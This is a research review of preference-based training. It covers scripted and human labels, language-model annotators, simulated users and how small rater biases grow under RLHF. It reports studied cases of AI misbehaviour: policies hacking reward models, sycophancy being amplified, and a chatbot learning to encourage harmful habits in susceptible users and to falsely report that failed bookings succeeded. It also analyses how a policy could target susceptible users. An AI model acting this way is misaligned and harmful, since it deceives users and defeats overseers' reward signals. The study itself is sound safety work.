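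Their evidence for this is limited because they ran the human version only once and the scripted version five times. Their method is also unusually well protected against bad labels. Raters compare only subgoals, such as intermediate locations for the robot, and a separate low-level policy learns to reach them without human feedback. A poor subgoal wastes time, but it doesn't teach the low-level policy that failing is good. When people rate a chatbot's answers, by contrast, the reward model scores the answer itself, and there is no separate policy that learns without their ratings.

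Once the method had some labels, adding more hardly mattered either. With no labels, it needed an average of 3,522 episodes to succeed every time. With 10 scripted labels every 25 episodes it needed 1,565, and with 50 it needed 1,406. Since five times as many labels shortened training by only about a tenth, the method probably needs just rough guidance, which raters can provide even if they are wrong fairly often.

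Newer methods are still often tested with scripted labels. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that can start from as few as ten labeled pairs. It uses a video model to match unlabeled clips to labeled ones, then copies the preferences to thousands of new pairs. For the simulated walking and robot-arm tasks, a script supplied the ten labels by comparing true rewards, which the paper describes as common practice. A person might get one or two of the ten wrong, and the method could then copy each mistake to many new pairs. Tests with an error-free script can't measure how much damage that would do.

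### Good scores can hide bad labels

The comparisons of human and scripted labels rely mostly on policy performance, which can be a poor measure of label quality. *CLARIFY* (2025) avoids D4RL, the benchmark behind the maze, walking and hopping tasks, because policies can score well on it even with wrong rewards. Offline methods usually keep the policy close to the recorded movements, and some of those recordings are already good. Human and scripted labels could therefore produce equally good policies because neither has much effect on the result.

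Two tasks in which a robot hand manipulates a pen show how hard such results are to interpret. According to *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026), human labels contradicted the true reward in 60% of pairs on one task and 55% on the other, while coin flips would contradict it in about half. Yet An and colleagues' method, trained on human labels for these tasks, scored 76.3 and 75.1, compared with 53.8 and 51.3 for IQL with the true reward. These scores could mean that the raters noticed something useful that the reward leaves out, or that the method succeeded mostly by imitating the recordings, which included human demonstrations.

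The choice of raters also limits what we can learn from these studies about ordinary people. In *LEMUR* (2026), as in Kim and colleagues' study, the researchers provided the human labels themselves. One was told to prefer fast running and the other calm, low-effort movement. *LEMUR* presents this as a test of feasibility, not of how non-experts behave. People who know the task and the method are probably harder to fool than most raters, so they are a poor choice for studying exploitation.

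Few of these studies measured exploitation, which requires checking whether the reward model's score keeps rising while the true score falls. Ibarz and colleagues did this by freezing reward models from successful runs and training new policies against them. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new policies learned to raise the predicted reward while the game score fell sharply. But these reward models had apparently learned from scripted labels with no planted errors, so the policies were exploiting errors in how the models had learned the labels rather than mistakes by raters.

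When Ibarz and colleagues kept collecting labels during training, they found no lasting exploitation of this kind, because new labels could penalize a trick once the policy started using it. New labels only help if the rater sees the trick as bad. In Pong, the contractors labeled throughout training, and the policy still learned to drop the ball for an easy hit, presumably because the hit looked good to them every time.

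## When do language-model annotators reproduce the results of human feedback?

A script can read the score in a video game, but an essay or a piece of advice has no built-in score. So researchers who want cheap labels for a chatbot's answers usually prompt a language model to pick the better of two. The model may or may not make the same mistakes as people.

How closely a language-model annotator must resemble people depends on what the researcher wants to learn. The easiest requirement is that it agrees with people about as often as they agree with one another. It is harder to match their biases, such as a preference for long answers, and harder still to match their spread of opinion, because one model asked the same question twice tends to give the same answer. An annotator that meets all these requirements could still fail to reproduce what happens in training, where small differences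 between its labels and people's can grow. The most demanding requirement is that a model trained with the annotator does as well with real people as the simulation predicted.

### Can a language model replace one of the raters?

Suppose a language model picks the same answer as the majority of human raters in 68% of comparisons. To interpret that figure, we need to know how often a single rater agrees with the majority. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns this comparison between the model and a single rater into a statistical test, which needs at least three raters and 50 to 100 items.

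The test leaves out one rater at a time. For each item, it compares how well the model and the absent rater agree with everyone else. Let $\rho^f$ be the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the rater, and $\rho^h$ the share on which the rater does at least as well as the model. Ties count toward both. The model beats that rater if a t-test rejects the hypothesis

$$\rho^f \le \rho^h - \varepsilon$$

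The margin $\varepsilon$ makes the test easier for the model to pass because the model is cheaper than human raters. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. The model passes if, after a correction for multiple tests, it beats at least half of the raters.

Suppose that in 100 comparisons, the model agrees more closely with the other raters 20 times, a crowdworker does so 15 times, and they tie 65 times. Then $\rho^f$ is 0.85 and $\rho^h$ is 0.80, and with a margin of 0.1 the model wins ($p < 0.01$). Against an expert, the model would win even if it agreed more closely 15 times and the expert 20 times. A model that passes is therefore good enough for the price, but it may be slightly worse than the people it replaces.

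MT-Bench, in which experts compare two chatbot conversations, was the closest to RLHF of the ten datasets that Calderon and colleagues used. With a plain prompt, none of the six language models they tested beat any of the three experts. GPT-4o matched the majority verdict most often, 68% of the time.

Newer models still fail this kind of test more often than they pass. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) revises the procedure for datasets where different people label different items, as is common with preference data. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's label, and checks that disagreement rises by no more than 10%. The paper tests 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6, on 20 datasets. The models passed in 35% of the 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 47% when each used its best prompting method.

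People who rate AI outputs may also agree little with each other, which leaves little agreement for a model to match. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, human agreement was below 0.2 on most datasets in which people compared generated outputs. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass the test when human agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when agreement is at least 0.2.

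Both tests measure whether a model can do a rater's job, not whether it behaves like a group of raters. Calderon and colleagues prove that, when labels are categories, the best possible judge always gives the majority vote, which makes it more uniform than any real group. In Omar and colleagues' simulations, a judge that followed the larger of two groups often passed even though it ignored the smaller one. They offer a stricter variant that also rejects a model if it makes the panel more consistent than people are.

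Testing a judge on a random sample is also a problem for research on exploitation. A sample of 100 comparisons might include only one or two answers that cite a real paper that doesn't support them, so the judge could pass without matching people on the answers that a policy would learn to produce.

### Thirteen annotators and a coin

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) wanted researchers to be able to develop training methods on simulated labels and then use them on human ones. So in *AlpacaFarm* they went beyond checking whether the two kinds of label agreed, and compared the results of running several methods with each.

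Dubois and colleagues started each run from LLaMA 7B, a small open model that they had first trained to follow instructions with 10,000 examples. This model wrote pairs of answers to another 10,000 instructions, and people and simulated annotators picked the better answer in each pair. The researchers then scored each trained model by how often its answers beat those of Davinci003, an OpenAI model of the time. Simulated annotators judged the models trained on simulated labels, and people judged those trained on human labels.

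The simulation used a pool of 13 annotators, made from five prompts for GPT-4, four for ChatGPT and four for Davinci003. The prompts differed in their format and examples, and two of the GPT-4 prompts included an instruction to prefer long or short answers. To reverse 25% of the choices in the training labels, Dubois and colleagues replaced half of the labels with coin flips, which also halved the cost. A thousand training labels cost $6, compared with $300 for human ones.

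Before the random reversals, the pool of simulated annotators agreed with the majority vote of three people on 65% of pairs, and a person left out of the vote agreed with it on 66%. The pool's preferences for length and lists were also similar to people's. People chose the longer answer 62% of the time and the pool 64%, while people chose answers with lists 69% of the time and the pool 63%. But the simulated annotators had biases of their own, toward whichever answer came first and toward answers from the model doing the judging. Dubois and colleagues shuffled the order of the answers to cancel the bias toward the first answer.

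Language-model and human labels ranked the models in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.98. That figure covers ten models, including GPT-4 and three others that Dubois and colleagues hadn't trained. Among the six they had trained, the correlation was 0.94. Two of those six were trained only to imitate example answers. The four that learned from preference labels came out in the same order both times, with the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO first. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to compare methods cheaply, but the test was limited to four methods, one small starting model and simple one-turn instructions.

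The win rates themselves matched less well. ChatGPT beat Davinci003 in 61% of comparisons according to the simulated annotators but in 53% according to people. PPO won 47% in the simulation and 55% when people did the labelling and judging. People therefore ranked the PPO model, which has 7 billion parameters, above ChatGPT. Dubois and colleagues suspect this happened because they had told ChatGPT to keep its answers short.

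### Agreement without overoptimization

A single GPT-4 prompt, which always gave the same verdict on the same pair, agreed with people about as often as the noisy pool did. When the policy was optimized harder against a reward model trained on human labels, its win rate rose and then fell. Labels from the noisy pool produced the same pattern, but with labels from the single prompt, the win rate kept rising.

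A researcher who had used only that prompt would have concluded that heavy optimization was safe and that best-of-1024 sampling was much better than PPO, although PPO did better with human labels.

Dubois and colleagues suspected that the labels from the single prompt were too consistent. They measured variance as how often one label differed from the majority of three others from the same source.

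| Annotator | Agreement with human majority | Variance | Overoptimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 66% | 0.35 | Yes |
| Pool of 13 | 65% | 0.26 | No |
| Pool of 13, 25% of labels reversed | Lower, because of the reversals | 0.43 | Yes |
| One GPT-4 prompt | 65% | 0.10 | No |

The table shows that the mixture of 13 annotators wasn't enough by itself to produce overoptimization. Most of the effect came from randomly reversing labels, which also seemed to cause some overoptimization when added to the single GPT-4 prompt. Dubois and colleagues tried reversing 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35% of the labels, and chose 25% because it was the lowest rate that produced the effect. So the simulator matches people on this point partly because its designers tuned it to, and the match doesn't show how much noise real raters add.

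It also doesn't show that noise was the cause with human raters. Random reversals cancel out with enough labels, but with only 10,000 the reward model also fits some of the random errors, and the policy finds answers that the reward model overrates by chance.

The experiment couldn't have detected a policy exploiting raters' systematic errors, because it measured quality by what people preferred. Training lengthened answers from an average of 278 characters for the starting model to 570 with best-of-16 sampling. If raters mistake length for quality when they label the training data, they will probably do so again when they judge the trained model's answers, and the win rate will rise. The win rate falls only when the policy does something that raters dislike.

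### The most faithful simulator trained the worst model

Dubois and colleagues also asked people to judge PPO models that had trained on simulated labels. The starting model had a human win rate of 44%. Training on labels from the noisy pool, which had best reproduced the course of human training, left the rate at 43%. Labels from the single GPT-4 prompt raised it to 50%, and human labels raised it to 55%.

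Dubois and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between faithfulness and performance. A noisy simulator is better for comparing methods, while a consistent one is better for training a model to release. A language model that supplies good training labels may therefore be a poor substitute for people in later studies of how training goes wrong.

Some settings didn't carry over either. The penalty for drifting from the starting model worked best at 0.02 with human labels and at 0.002 with simulated ones. Dubois and colleagues attribute this partly to differences in reward scale. A tenfold change in this penalty can determine whether a mild bias barely affects the policy or dominates its behavior, so a setting that is safe in simulation may not be safe with human raters.

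The human raters were also an unusual group. The researchers kept the 16 of 34 applicants who agreed with them most often, all above 70%, on a test of 25 questions chosen because most of the researchers agreed on the answer. The researchers later dropped a worker whose choices matched GPT-4's only about half the time, and deleted that worker's labels. Both decisions are understandable as quality control, but they make the raters more like one another, and the second makes them more like the simulator. A less selective group might have agreed with the pool less than 65% of the time.

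### When the bias is in the answers

The bias in *AlpacaFarm*'s labels came from the annotators, but in the alignment tampering experiments it came from the policy, whose better answers tended to contain the word "AI". GPT-4.1 labeled pairs of these answers, and Hahm and colleagues checked whether people would label them the same way.

Twenty people recruited through the crowdworking site Prolific each read four answers to each of 50 prompts and picked the best and the worst. After dropping seven prompts where someone had picked the same answer for both, 993 remained. When only one of the two picked answers contained the keyword, people had chosen that answer as the best 96% of the time, and GPT-4.1 had done so more than 99% of the time.

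This close match is surprising, because the people and GPT-4.1 often disagreed about individual answers. They chose the same best answer for 54% of prompts and the same worst answer for 42%, where guessing would give 25%. The skew survived because the difference in quality was easy to see, even for an annotator without humanlike tastes. Hahm and colleagues had trained the policy on helpful answers that contained the word "AI" and on answers that lacked the word and told users to do harmful things with no warning.

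That makes the result more likely to hold for other raters than one that depends on the annotator's own bias. Hahm and colleagues also tested policies with a smaller difference in quality, but they used only GPT-4.1's labels for those. When the answers with the keyword were just slightly better, only the winning answer had the keyword in 22.6% of pairs, and only the losing answer had it in 0.7%. When the two kinds of answer were about equally good, answers with the keyword lost slightly more often than they won. Raters' care and preferences matter more in close cases like these, so people might well differ from GPT-4.1.

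Hahm and colleagues didn't train a model on the human labels. But they found that a dataset amplified the keyword under best-of-$n$ sampling even when only 5% of its pairs had the keyword in the winner alone and the rest came from an ordinary preference dataset. About 36% of the human-labeled pairs had the keyword in the winner alone, so they would probably have had the same effect. It is still an open question whether normal training ever produces a policy whose quality is tied to an unwanted habit in this way.

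### Practicing with simulated users

Language models can also replace people by writing the user's side of a conversation. A simulated user can affect training without rating anything, because it determines which situations the assistant is trained on.

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small, 3-billion-parameter assistant, changing only the simulated user to measure its effect. Two other language models scored the conversations to provide the reward. In one version, the simulated user was a language model prompted to role-play a person with a particular goal. In another, it was the same model fine-tuned on what people had typed in WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations.

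Then 283 people each worked with the assistants on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement for at least five turns. On each turn, they saw replies from two assistants side by side and chose the better one. The table compares their choices with the assistants' scores in simulation, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Assistant | Score with role-played users | Score with users modeled on real ones | Human win rate against starting assistant |
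|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assistant | 68.5 | 60.9 | n/a |
| Trained with role-played users | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Trained with users modeled on real ones | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

Training an assistant with role-played users raised its score with those users by 20 points, but people liked it no better than the starting assistant (the 95% confidence interval for its win rate was 46.5% to 54.9%). A second assistant was trained with more realistic simulated users, based on real conversations. People preferred it to the first in 57.3% of direct comparisons (95% interval 53.4% to 61.1%), but a test with role-played users would have rated the two as equally good. The more realistic simulated users did rate the second assistant higher, although they still rated the first well above the starting assistant.

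Suh and colleagues also tried to make the role-play more realistic. They gave one simulator a real user's opening message and another a goal and a personality, such as being impatient. Language models then judged the resulting assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 tasks from real conversations. The assistant trained with basic role-play beat the starting assistant 55.4% of the time, compared with 59.9% for the version with real openings, 61.3% for the version with personalities and 68.4% for the fine-tuned simulator. WildBench comes from the same source as the fine-tuned simulator's training data, which may have favored the assistant trained with that simulator. People never tested the assistants trained with the two modified role-play simulators.

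Replacing the role-playing simulator with a newer and larger model moved the win rate from 61.3% to 63.3%, a difference too small to be conclusive. Increasing the size of the fine-tuned simulator from 7 to 32 billion parameters raised the win rate from 67.9% to 75.0%. Suh and colleagues suggest that a better role-playing model writes more fluent messages without becoming more like a typical user, whereas a larger fine-tuned model learns more from the human data.

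### Polite customers

Role-play fails partly because simulated users are too easy to deal with. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated customers in $\tau$-bench, a test of customer-service agents, with 451 people. The participants took on 165 tasks, such as booking a flight or returning an order, with the same AI agent that was tested with 31 user simulators. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favorable one.

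Real customers required more work from the agent. About 29% of their messages were very short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and 15% were polite, compared with 49% of GPT-4o's. Simulated customers tended to provide names, order numbers and dates at once, and when something went wrong they usually suggested another approach instead of complaining.

Their ratings were also too positive. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's likeness to a human 1.11 points higher than people did, more than half of the scale, and its own willingness to use the agent again 0.83 points higher. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task. As with the lenient raters in PluriHarms, this would distort preference labels only if the extra points went mostly to certain kinds of answer, such as friendly ones that don't solve the problem, and average ratings can't show whether they did.

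A fixed rule did no better at matching people's judgments. $\tau$-bench marks a task as passed if the agent leaves the database in the expected state. People considered 71% of the failed conversations successful and 33% of the passed ones unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of the disagreement arises because an agent can correctly refuse a request that company policy forbids, and some may come from known errors in the benchmark.

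Zhou and colleagues combined their measures of behavior, task success and ratings into an index from 0 to 100. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulator scored 76.0. To make GPT-5-mini act more like people, the researchers gave it a persona based on their findings and tested it on 50 tasks. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The trial was small, but it is a reason for caution about personas in general, including those that researchers give to simulated judges of AI debates.

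Training on real conversations didn't reliably help here either. UserLM-8B, which was trained on WildChat like Suh and colleagues' best simulator, scored only 62.0. In some conversations it introduced itself as the customer-service agent instead of playing the customer. The study attributes such specialized models' poor results to difficulty following detailed instructions. A $\tau$-bench customer has to stick to a precise brief, whereas someone getting help with a blog post can change direction at any time. The same kind of simulator can therefore imitate users well in one task and badly in another.

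### The users that simulators leave out

Simulated users can match real users on average but leave out the unusual ones. This would be serious if, for example, a manipulative policy worked only on a few gullible users. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) looks for such gaps by comparing 24 simulators with real WildChat users, using 5,000 conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing.

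A language model first described how each user behaved, including how they made requests, reacted to answers and provided background. The researchers then sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters. When 15 people saw two descriptions from one cluster and one from another, they picked the odd one out 87% of the time, so the clusters do seem to capture real similarities. If $P(c)$ is the share of real users in cluster $c$ and $Q(c)$ the share of simulated ones, the behavior that a simulator misses is

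$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_c P(c)\,\log\frac{P(c)}{Q(c)}$$

This is the same KL divergence that measures how far a policy drifts in training. A habit shared by 10% of real users but only 1% of simulated ones adds $0.1 \times \log 10$, or 0.23, to the sum. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ instead measures behavior that the simulator produces but real users don't.

A third measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, covers both faults. It was 0.028 for coding and 0.020 for writing between two sets of real users with similar goals. The closest general-purpose simulator, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.246 for coding and 0.466 for writing. UserLM-8B did better on writing, at 0.411, but its training data overlapped with the test conversations. The larger gap for writing fits Suh and colleagues' finding that realistic simulated users helped most with creative writing and made no clear difference in math and coding,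 where success depends less on how the user behaves.

Larger models weren't consistently closer to people. Llama's 8-billion-parameter model came closer than its 70-billion-parameter model on both tasks. In a preliminary test on writing, a small Qwen model resembled real users more before it was trained as an assistant. If that holds more widely, the training that makes a chatbot helpful and cooperative may also make it worse at imitating the people it talks to.

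Combining simulators was more promising. Most of the 24 behaved alike, but pairing two with different blind spots came closer to the real distribution than either one alone. Mehri and colleagues measured this for behavior, and it isn't yet clear whether an assistant trained with such a mixture would do better with people. Dubois and colleagues had similarly found that disagreements among their 13 annotators came mainly from the choice of underlying model. Using a few different models probably adds more variety than giving one model a dozen different prompts.

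## What changes when only some raters make the error?

A scripted annotator with a planted error behaves like a population in which everyone has the same weakness. In a real group, only some raters would open the cited paper and notice that it doesn't support the answer. Say a share $p$ of raters are susceptible and choose an answer whose citation doesn't support it over a sound answer 90% of the time, while the other raters choose it 20% of the time.

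If all their labels go into one pool, the flawed answer wins this share of comparisons:

$$0.9p + 0.2(1-p) = 0.2 + 0.7p$$

That exceeds one half only if $p$ is above 3/7, or about 43%. When 30% of raters are susceptible, the flawed answer wins 41% of the time, and the Bradley–Terry model scores it at $\log(0.41/0.59) = -0.36$ relative to the sound answer. Training on this score makes unsupported citations rarer, so the minority's error seems to do no harm.

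But the flawed answer's relative score is $\log(0.9/0.1) = +2.20$ among susceptible raters alone and $-1.39$ among the others. A policy that can tell the groups apart can therefore still gain reward by giving unsupported citations to susceptible people and sound answers to everyone else. This works only if the reward depends on who is asking, either because the person who receives the answer also rates it or because the reward model's input includes information about that person. A reward model given only the question and the answer scores the flaw at −0.36 for everyone.

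### How a slight preference grows in training

If half of the raters are susceptible, the flawed answer wins 55% of comparisons. That is a weak bias, but training enlarges it. Because the best policy under the KL penalty weights each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, a flawed answer that raters choose a share $q$ of the time has its odds multiplied by

$$\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The table shows the result for a penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, which raises the ratio to the tenth power.

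| Raters choose the flaw | Its odds multiply by | Final rate if it starts at 5% | Final rate if it starts at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41% | 0.026 | 0.14% | Below 0.001% |
| 55% | 7.4 | 28% | 0.07% |
| 90% | 3.5 billion | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

The 55% bias does substantial harm if the starting model already makes the error fairly often, but a trick that starts out rare stays rare. Under the scripted 90% bias, both the common error and the rare trick become dominant. An experiment with a strong planted error can therefore exaggerate how readily a policy adopts tricks that it almost never uses at first.

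These figures assume that the reward model matches the raters' choice probabilities exactly, that the flawed and sound answers differ in nothing else that affects the score, and that training finds the best possible policy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, drop the assumption about equal scores. Let $g$ be 1 for a flawed answer and 0 for a sound one. They prove that the flaw's rate changes by

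$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left(g,\; e^{r/\beta}\right)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[e^{r/\beta}\right]}$$

The flaw spreads if flawed answers from the starting model have a higher average $e^{r/\beta}$ than sound ones. The exponential gives the most weight to the highest scores, so a few flawed answers that raters score very highly can make the flaw spread even if most flawed answers score badly.

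Even when raters prefer a flaw in most comparisons, it may also fail to spread. Suppose raters compare a flawed answer with ten equally likely sound ones. They choose the flawed answer 60% of the time against nine of them, but only 1% of the time against the tenth, which is excellent. The flawed answer wins 54% of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds of winning are −0.09, so light training makes it rarer.

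Best-of-$n$ sampling is less sensitive to the size of the bias because it uses only the ranking of the scores. If 5% of answers contain the flaw and nothing else affects the score, best-of-16 returns a flawed answer 56% of the time, whether raters prefer flawed answers 55% or 90% of the time. In practice, other differences in quality would often outweigh a small bonus for the flaw, but a weak human bias and a strong scripted one can still look the same under this method.

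Shapira and colleagues tested their theory on sycophancy (here, agreeing with a user's false belief), using public reward models with no planted error. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of questions. Best-of-$n$ sampling then increased agreement on those questions and reduced it on the rest, as the theory predicts.

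Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that stops the flaw from spreading, which is to subtract a penalty from the score of every flawed answer. In the 55% example, a penalty of 0.20 would hold the rate at 5%, but it would be far too small for a policy that had identified the users for whom the flaw is worth 2.20. The correction also needs a program that can reliably detect the flaw, and they didn't test the correction in training.

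### Errors that raters share

Developers often ask several people to label the same pair and keep the majority verdict. If each of three raters errs 30% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability

$$3(0.3)^2(0.7) + (0.3)^3 = 0.216$$

If all three raters always make the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong 30% of the time. If they make the same mistakes on half of the pairs and err independently on the other half, it is wrong 25.8% of the time.

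Voting can make the problem worse, because it strengthens whichever answer the pool favors. With 30% of raters susceptible, panels of three drawn at random cut the flawed answer's share of wins from 41% to 37%. With half of them susceptible, panels raise it from 55% to 57.5%. At $\beta = 0.1$, this 2.5-point increase raises the policy's final rate of unsupported citations from 28% to 52%.

Raters can share an error because they work under the same conditions, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* suggests, or because they understand the task in the same unintended way. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another. A rater who reads it as "supportive" may do so consistently, so checking whether raters contradict themselves wouldn't reveal the problem.

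### One score for people who disagree

The 43% threshold applies when raters choose between two answers. With more answers, a smaller minority can decide the result. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that when the labels depend on something the reward model can't see, such as who the rater was, Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count. This voting rule scores each option by its average chance of beating the others.

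In a hypothetical example, raters rank three answers. One is correct but has no citation, one is subtly wrong and cites a real source that doesn't support it, and one is worse still and has a garbled citation. Careful raters, who make up 60% of the pool, rank them in that order. The other 40% always prefer an answer with a citation, so they put the subtly wrong answer first, the one with the garbled citation second and the correct one last.

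| Answer | Chance of beating the other two | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, no citation | 60% and 60% | 60% |
| Subtly wrong, real citation | 40% and 100% | 70% |
| Worse, garbled citation | 40% and 0% | 20% |

The subtly wrong answer gets the highest reward, although most raters prefer the correct one. In this example, that happens once a third of raters are susceptible. The theorem assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give any answer any score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that real reward models see few comparisons and have to generalize across questions, which obscures the voting rule.

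Pooling also leaves out how much an answer matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so training removes information that a minority badly needs. A method that treated minority preferences as errors and suppressed them would do harm here, because the minority is right.

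Their remedy is to have the reward model predict a range of possible scores for each answer. They tested it on human comparisons in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. The method detected the conflict without being told which instructions applied. Judging answers by the low end of their range also made the reward model much less likely to prefer answers that complied with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. A wide range would show that unsupported citations divide raters, but not which raters were right. Judging answers by the low end could also penalize the information about Pell Grants.

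### Targeting 2% of users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a policy would learn to treat susceptible users differently. The policy was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open chatbot, trained on feedback from simulated users. In the main test of targeting, users told a therapy chatbot about a problem such as gambling, drinking or overspending, and another copy of the same language model rated the reply from 1 to 10 on the user's behalf. Training then encouraged replies like those in the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations and discouraged replies like those in the lowest-rated sixteenth.

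One line in the rating prompt determined which users were open to manipulation. In the overspending scenario, susceptible users wanted the chatbot to "affirm their decision to overspend", and the others wanted it to tell them not to. The chatbot never received that line, but it did receive notes about the user, supposedly from earlier sessions, which described susceptible users as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

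Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the policy learned to encourage their harmful behavior while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. It scored about the same as before training on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. A test can easily miss the harmful responses if it averages over users or leaves out the notes that trigger them.

Williams and colleagues then changed the clue, using a population in which half of the users were susceptible. The policy learned the harmful behavior faster when the notes mentioned only a favorite color, red for susceptible users and blue for the others. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" had made the model more careful at first. When there were no notes and the opening messages differed only subtly, the policy had trouble telling users apart after one message but could do so after two. When the opening messages were identical,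 it had to rely on the rest of the conversation, and gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others.

Mixing in ordinary safety data did little to prevent the behavior, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training set. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations often but not always helped. In a separate booking task, the chatbot had learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. With the filter, it stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking instead.

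### What would have to hold among real users

The therapy experiment made some users prefer validation and gave them a visible sign of that preference. It shows that a policy can learn which users want harmful encouragement, even if they are rare. It doesn't establish that real people have such fixed preferences, or that a policy could change the preferences of someone who starts out wanting good advice.

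Clues about real people are also less reliable. In the citation example, suppose that 2% of users are susceptible and that the reward reflects the pooled choices of everyone who shows a certain clue. The flaw increases the reward only if more than 43% of the users who show the clue are susceptible, so the clue would have to be about 37 times as common among susceptible users as among others. If 30% of all users were susceptible, it would only have to be 1.75 times as common.

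Favorite color easily met that standard because the experimenters made it a perfect clue, but conversation alone did not. If the policy kept its 75% and 20% rates in a population with 2% susceptible users, about 93% of its harmful replies would go to people who didn't want them. Williams and colleagues expect the rates to change with the mix of users, because when susceptible users are rare, a policy does better to avoid harmful replies to users it can't classify confidently. Identifying a 2% minority among real users would probably require stored notes or a long conversation.

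The person who receives the answer must also influence the reward. Williams and colleagues note that a model usually knows nothing about the paid annotator who will judge its output, so it can exploit only weaknesses common across the group. Annotators who chat with the model before rating it and users who click a thumbs-up button are exceptions. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that people who rate answers to their own questions also make reward models more sycophantic, because they may share the mistake in the question.

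### How much people differ

People differ in how easily an AI system sways them, but questionnaires predict these differences poorly. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had chatbots argue for assigned answers to science and logic questions. In three experiments with US undergraduates, they also measured susceptibility to persuasion with an established questionnaire. Participants who scored one standard deviation higher were only 3.9 percentage points more likely to be persuaded, compared with a 70-point gap between the two groups in the citation example.

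People with a higher need for cognition, a liking for effortful thought, were harder to persuade, and this trait accounted for most of the questionnaire's predictive power. Participants who rated themselves as more expert in a subject answered more questions correctly but were no better at resisting the chatbot. People's susceptibility may vary more than these figures suggest, because each participant discussed only five questions, too few to measure one person's susceptibility well.

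Findings on other traits are inconsistent. In *When AI Persuades* (2026), older people and those with graduate degrees were less susceptible to misleading AI explanations, while people who initially trusted AI more were more susceptible. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), neither trust in AI nor self-reported knowledge of it predicted who was persuaded. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) found that people who rated their AI knowledge highly relied on the AI more, but their opinions didn't shift more. These studies measured different outcomes, which may explain some of the inconsistency.

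Country may be a stronger predictor. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), a Google DeepMind study of 10,101 people, tested AI persuasion about public policy, investments and food supplements. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or US in 22 of 24 comparisons of beliefs and actions. On public policy and supplements, they were more likely to commit to an action or give up money, even though fewer became more convinced of their initial view. But these tests compared outcomes, not how much the AI changed them relative to static information cards, so some of the difference could come from participants in India being more willing in general to sign a petition or donate.

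### Can a model tell who is susceptible?

Language models can infer a good deal about people from their writing. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) cites studies where models inferred demographic traits, depression and stress from text that didn't state them. Personality is harder to infer. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) found that models had trouble judging traits such as how well someone handles stress unless the person used emotional language.

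However, a policy only needs a pattern that predicts the reward, and it can find one without identifying a trait, as the favorite-color experiment showed. Stored information about users could supply such a pattern. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports that this kind of context often makes existing models more sycophantic.

A user's confidence about a particular question may be a more useful clue than any lasting trait. Jones and colleagues estimated that a chatbot would talk people out of a correct answer 82% of the time when they were 50% sure of it, and 60% of the time when they were 90% sure. These estimates measure persuasion, and a persuaded user won't necessarily give a higher rating. But people often say how sure they are when they ask a question, so a model could detect this from a single message.

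## Do models trained on feedback learn to mislead real people?

Jones and colleagues' chatbots talked students out of correct answers, but the researchers had told the chatbots what to argue. A more worrying possibility is that ordinary training on feedback teaches a model to mislead people without anyone asking for it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported that this happens. The paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, and a dispute about its methods followed.

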